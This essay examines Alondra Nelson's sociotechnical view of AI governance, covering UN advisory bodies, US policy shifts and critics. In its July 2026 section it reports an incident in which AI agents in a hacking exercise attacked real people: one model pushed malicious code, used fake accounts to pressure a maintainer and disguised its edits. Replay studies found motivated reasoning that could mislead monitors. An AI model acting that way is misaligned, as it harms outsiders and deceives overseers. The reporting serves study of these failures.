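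The group also wanted national rules to be "interoperable", meaning that countries would keep different laws but recognise one another's assessments, as some trade agreements already provide. It modelled this on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets minimum safety standards for aviation and audits states' compliance with them.

The aviation model is attractive because it gives governments a common minimum while leaving them in charge, but it would be harder to apply to AI. Governments broadly agree on what a plane crash is, whereas the group expected each jurisdiction to set its own thresholds for fairness and safety, so a common minimum could cover only what all of them agreed on. The group did not mention AI that humans could no longer control. It did include biosecurity and cybersecurity among the subjects that suited the UN, and those may be easier to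 agree on than discrimination.

The White House nominated Nelson to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her, according to data.org's profile *Alondra Nelson*. The body had 39 members from 33 countries and worked for a year from 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*.

In 2024 they made seven recommendations, which the United Nations lists in the final report:

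- an international scientific panel on AI
- a regular policy dialogue between governments
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network to help countries build expertise
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for sharing data
- an AI office in the UN Secretariat

The advisory body also discussed an international AI agency but did not include it among its seven recommendations. Like the Working Group, the body looked for gaps in existing arrangements, though it found enough to justify several new institutions. Nelson was one of 39 members, and readers can't tell from the report which ideas were hers.

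The UN General Assembly has since created the scientific panel and the dialogue. The United Nations said the panel, which first met in March 2026, would publish yearly reports on AI's capabilities and risks so that governments depend less on what the laboratories choose to tell them. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's success depends on keeping governments' trust without letting them dictate its findings.

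Catastrophic risk is prominent in the panel's work. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, and Maria Ressa, a journalist whom the Working Group had thanked for her help with its UN paper. When the panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Bengio pointed to growing evidence that AI systems deceive people. He said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

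The first dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. They did not agree on much. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, did not mention human rights. They agreed more on giving every country access to the technology. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs must also seek agreement on priorities, which will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology.

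### What Nelson has said about extinction

Nelson has been more sceptical in interviews than the Working Group was in its papers. In May 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, Stening (2023) asked her in *Renowned tech scholar and ex-Biden official talks AI hype, White House work* about the fear that a superintelligent AI might subjugate or kill people. She placed it on a "spectrum of risks" with discrimination, surveillance and disinformation. She said the jury was "still out on superintelligence" because it wasn't clear what the word meant or how anyone would know that a system had reached that level.

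Nelson was "not terribly compelled" by the argument that people could neither understand nor control AI. She was also a little sceptical of winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who said they had no power over what they had made. She wanted them to use their brilliance to create a better future.

This is a good argument about responsibility, since people who build a dangerous thing shouldn't talk as if no one had caused it. It is weaker as an argument about control, because knowing how to build a powerful system doesn't mean knowing how to make it safe, and alignment researchers were worried about that gap.

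Despite her scepticism, Nelson told Foreign Policy that year that it was up to governments and lawmakers, listening to the public, to create the guardrails, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How to Regulate AI*. Foreign Policy adds that she did not want Microsoft and OpenAI to regulate themselves, and that she urged the United States to find ways to work with China on the "significant risk" from AI.

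By 2026 her main complaint was about the people giving the warnings. She told Green that developers had released a product and then announced that everyone would be extinct, that it was too powerful, and that they wouldn't pause. She thought these "well-meaning scientists" lacked self-awareness, and she partly blamed them for the public's distrust of AI. Her complaint has some force against a company that warns of extinction while racing to build the next model, but much less against academics who have no product to sell. It also doesn't show whether the warnings are true.

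Nelson did not object when governments moved away from the subject. The 2025 Paris summit had shifted slightly away from what she called "a hard safety frame in that narrow AI safety way", and she told Hendrix that nobody should have been surprised. But she was still working on the technical side of accountability, and in the same interview she mentioned a new paper, written with about 30 other people, on how independent researchers could detect flaws in highly capable general-purpose systems. The Working Group had asked for much the same thing in June 2023.

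### After January 2025

For a while, the federal government seemed to be carrying out some of the Working Group's recommendations. After Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to work on testing advanced models. On 13 September 2024, Nelson's lab brought the Safety Institute's staff together with academics and civil society groups to discuss benchmarks and risk assessment, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

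President Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. His administration kept the Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In April 2025, it also replaced Biden's rules on how federal agencies use AI. The new rules still required agencies to test high-impact systems before using them and to give people a way to appeal, two protections also in the Blueprint. They applied only to the government's own systems, so they did not help someone a private bank had turned down.

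Trump did not need to repeal the Blueprint because it was never law. In Nelson and Green, Nelson told listeners that schools still teach it and that Harvard Business School uses it as a case study. She calls it "civic infrastructure" because people stuck with an unhelpful chatbot can learn from it that they aren't wrong to expect better. Although this may change what people ask for, it doesn't give them a new way to get it.

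Nelson also looked for allies in the new administration. She suggested to Hendrix that its complaints about ideological bias in AI might connect it with people who had long complained about other kinds of bias. By early 2026 she did not expect the federal government to regulate, and she was appealing to companies' interest in their reputations and in winning customers' trust. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), which introduces a podcast interview with her, describes a similar shift in Canada. The podcast's host had joined a Canadian government task force on AI and found that only four of its 30 members were focused on safety.

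She also judged at the time that AI governance was probably the only bipartisan issue left in American politics, and that judgement may prove more useful. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 after candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

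## How was the argument received, and how well does it stand up?

Nelson's argument quickly found readers, many of whom already held similar views. Lazar and Nelson's one-page editorial had 74 citations by August 2026, which is respectable for its length but doesn't suggest that it redirected a field. The word "sociotechnical" came into use in workshops, policy briefs and a research agenda, some of which cited her. Critics who address her directly are harder to find, because most of the serious objections are to views she shares with others. Two pieces of research in 2026 made it possible to test one of those objections.

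### From a coal mine to a research agenda

The research institute Data & Society did the most to explain the idea to lawmakers. Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, cite the editorial in their first footnote as one sign that the word "sociotechnical" was spreading. They trace the word to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output, but unhappy miners slowed down and wiped out much of the gain. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute found that the men had worked in small, stable teams, paid by the weight of coal they dug, and that the machines had broken up the teams. Neither better machines nor a talk with the miners would have solved the problem, so the researchers treated the miners and machines as one "socio-technical system".

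Chen and Metcalf complain that the word "sociotechnical" has since become vague, and they note that even the Blueprint never defined it. They see its practical use as extending developers' responsibility to what their products do after release.

The Stanford workshop that Lazar helped organise met on 16 and 17 November 2023, four months after the editorial. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report an argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, that starts from alignment theory and ends near Nelson's position. He and Simon Zhuang had studied an agent who cares about several independent things but can measure only some of them. If she has a powerful optimiser improve the things she can measure, then under mild assumptions the result eventually becomes arbitrarily bad by her own standards, because those improvements come at the expense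 of the things she can't measure.

Hadfield-Menell then replaced the single agent with many people who each care about something different, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. Anyone whose concern the developers leave out misses the benefits and also ends up worse off. Members of the audience pointed out that real concerns are often connected, which might mean the conclusion doesn't follow. Still, alignment researchers would probably find this argument for wide participation the easiest to accept, since it uses their own premises.

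Nelson offers no procedure for participation, but other speakers had tried it out. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented a study that drew rules for a chatbot from focus groups of women and members of three ethnic minorities in the United States. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project that asked 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on them. His team trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The two performed equally well, and the first showed slightly less bias on a standard test. This modestly supports consulting the public. But an AI company helped run each exercise, and some in the audience doubted that the process gave the rules much democratic legitimacy. Others worried that keeping only the principles with broad support would favour majorities.

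*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, followed in 2024 and came mostly from discussions at a different workshop, in Berkeley. It cites Lazar and Nelson to explain what a sociotechnical view is. One of the 14 authors came from the institute behind the pause letter. Their 15 proposals include legal liability, protection for whistleblowers, better ways to see how models work inside, and experiments on which kinds of public deliberation produce lasting agreement. They warn against "democracy washing" and want deliberation to have real power over decisions, but they left out ideas for new public institutions and changes to corporate structures, saying these did not involve novel research. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but it leaves out some of what Nelson cares about most.

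Andrew Critch and Stephen Casper, who both work on AI safety, reached similar views without citing her. Critch argues that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who uses it. For instance, an AI that reliably obeys its user will also help a user build a dangerous AI if asked.

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper says alignment would be enough only if AI's wider effects on society caused no catastrophe and the people in charge were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology, which mostly does what its users want, whether they are generating electricity or destroying cities. The remaining danger of nuclear war comes from institutions. Casper therefore wants more government capacity, more transparency and better preparation for disasters. His agreement with Nelson supports her argument more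 than another citation would, because he started from catastrophic risk and she started from discrimination.

### Can people steer a model its developers can't control?

Nelson wants the people AI affects to help decide how it behaves. An alignment researcher could answer that she has skipped the hard part, which is controlling the model. A citizens' assembly could agree on every detail of a model's conduct, but its decision would have no effect if the developers didn't know how to make the model comply. This problem would matter more as models became more powerful.

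A commenter on Casper's essay made a forceful version of this case, against Casper rather than Nelson. Without a solution to alignment, the commenter wrote, people would have a profitable recipe for summoning "more and more powerful demons". The commenter agreed that institutions matter too, and compared the situation with high-security biology laboratories, which somebody has to invent and somebody else has to persuade virologists to use. Inventing them would not be a waste of time, the commenter argued, just because some virologists refuse to use them.

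Casper replied that alignment methods are more likely than not good enough already. He also thinks that if AI causes a catastrophe, the people responsible probably won't have been following the best safety practices of their day. Nelson could give a less risky reply, that she and Lazar want social analysis as well as technical work. She calls thin alignment the "bare minimum", which implies that developers need it.

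### What happened in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it was running AI agents through a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with 122 runs in all across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in 10 of those runs, agents left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

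In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake accounts to press the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged it, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Many of the causes AISI lists are organisational. Its staff had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. They had accepted that risk with earlier models and, AISI admits, did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the agent treat the task as impossible within the rules. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, and the runs were not monitored live. Nelson's approach would lead an investigator to look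 for such causes, and testing the model more thoroughly would not have uncovered all of them.

It doesn't explain why the model was willing to deceive people, though, and some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to investigate this. During long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

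After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

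Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was part of the simulation. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers commonly use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it could mislead monitors, since a model's false justification can make an attack look acceptable.

These results count against Casper's view that alignment is already good enough, and they support the objection to Nelson. Few people would need a public consultation to decide that an AI shouldn't trick strangers into running malicious code. If thin alignment is the bare minimum, Mythos 5 did not meet it, because it could state the rule when asked but didn't reliably follow it. Correcting that is mostly technical work.

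Casper's other point held up better. AISI was not following what it now considers good practice, and a careful human stopped an attack that the model's training had not prevented. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". It has since worked to tighten security and monitoring. Such precautions help even when nobody can fix the model, but AISI concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases, and a more capable agent might have fooled the maintainer.

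The replays come from one incident and can't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. Some models also seem to notice when they are being tested, as the Working Group had warned in 2023 with little evidence. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

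### Nine agents and a sepsis program

A more encouraging result for Nelson comes from an experiment that kept the model the same and changed the organisation around it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, the condition in one of the Blueprint's examples. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs one agent did the whole job, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model.

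The teams usually made worse choices than lone agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the two weakest. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Those three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others.

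Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety. They got better results by naming one coder as safety lead and letting it change any part of the program. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification, and it brought the teams back to about the level of a lone agent.

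A safety test of the model by itself would have missed this problem, and that is very close to Nelson's argument. The evidence is less clear on other tasks. When the agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, only three points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gaps less well. All five models were made by Anthropic.

The remedy also depended on alignment. The safety lead ran on the same model as the other agents, and the researchers were trying to recover the relatively safe choices that this model made when alone. Giving the same authority to an agent that behaved as Mythos 5 did in July could make matters worse. So the alignment researcher's objection succeeds against anyone who thinks good organisation or public deliberation can replace technical control. It doesn't refute the position Lazar describes, in which both are necessary.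 Nelson's harsher remarks about alignment research, however, are hard to reconcile with that position.

### Whose word is "safety"?

People who study AI's present harms have a different reason to be wary of Nelson's approach. At the Stanford workshop, Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described how the AI safety community sustains itself through online forums, forecasting, prize competitions, and research at AI companies and sympathetic nonprofits. According to Data & Society's summary of a paper they wrote, Ahmed and her co-authors argued that this network built "a monopoly on the global discussion about AI". A scholar who adopts the word "safety" therefore joins an institution that others designed and largely fund, and she may get her own subfield while the companies continue to set the priorities.

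Chen and Metcalf report that leading AI companies often use the word "sociotechnical" for their own research, and that some technologists arguably use it to dismiss social problems as somebody else's job. They are criticizing the field and its vocabulary, not Nelson personally, but the criticism applies to her choice of words.

Her best defence is that she did not take the word "safety" from the companies, since the Blueprint had put it first among its principles before the quarrel of 2023. Governments were about to set up safety institutes, and critics who refused to use the word would have had less say in what those institutes did. A US federal advisory committee, for example, recommended that the American institute treat safety as "an expansive field" that included broader societal concerns. Both the British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, so winning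 the argument over the word may have mattered less than either side thought.

### Audits, costs and Congress

Opponents of regulation object to the remedies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, answered the same Commerce Department request in 2023 as Nelson's Working Group. His *Comments of the R Street Institute* criticised the Blueprint and the department's inquiry without criticising Nelson by name. He feared a system in which new products were "guilty until proven innocent" and had to pass a costly certification process before anyone could use them. He cited the European Commission's estimate that complying with its AI law would cost $193,000 to $330,000 at the start and $71,400 a year afterwards. Such sums might make a small company give up, though a large one would barely notice them.

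Thierer also argued that Congress had not authorised the inquiry and that no agency could make audits compulsory without clear permission from Congress. In his view, existing regulators and courts could deal with many of the harms after they happened. He doubted that auditors could measure fairness the way accountants check a ledger, because people in a diverse society disagree about what fairness means.

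Nelson can largely agree with him about legal authority, since she asked the Senate for laws on auditing. The Working Group's idea of attaching conditions to government purchases would also reach only companies that wanted the government's business. The objection about cost is stronger. Requirements that grow with the stakes would partly answer it, but a small company selling software to hospitals would still face a real expense.

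Thierer prefers remedies after the fact, which suit harms that a court can put right, such as an unfair refusal of credit, but suit a missed case of sepsis much less well. He and Nelson are closer on method than their politics suggest, since both want policy to focus on how a system performs in a specific context.

### Trust and adoption

Nelson and Thierer also agree that trust matters commercially. Nelson has appealed to companies' interest in winning customers' trust because she thinks a distrustful public will adopt AI more slowly. Thierer says that developers have "a powerful incentive to build widespread trust" so that people will adopt their systems.

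This is plausible where the user is also the customer. A parent who stops trusting a chatbot can cancel the subscription. It is much less plausible in many of the cases that concern Nelson most. Somebody else adopted the program that scored the mortgage applicant and the cameras in the delivery drivers' vans, and the applicant and drivers had little chance to refuse.

Rising use would not show that people trust AI, because an employee may dislike a chatbot and still use it every day at work. To support Nelson's claim, a study would have to follow people who were free to refuse AI and find out whether distrust led them to do so. Where people cannot refuse, their distrust can restrain a company only if a regulator, court or legislature acts on it.
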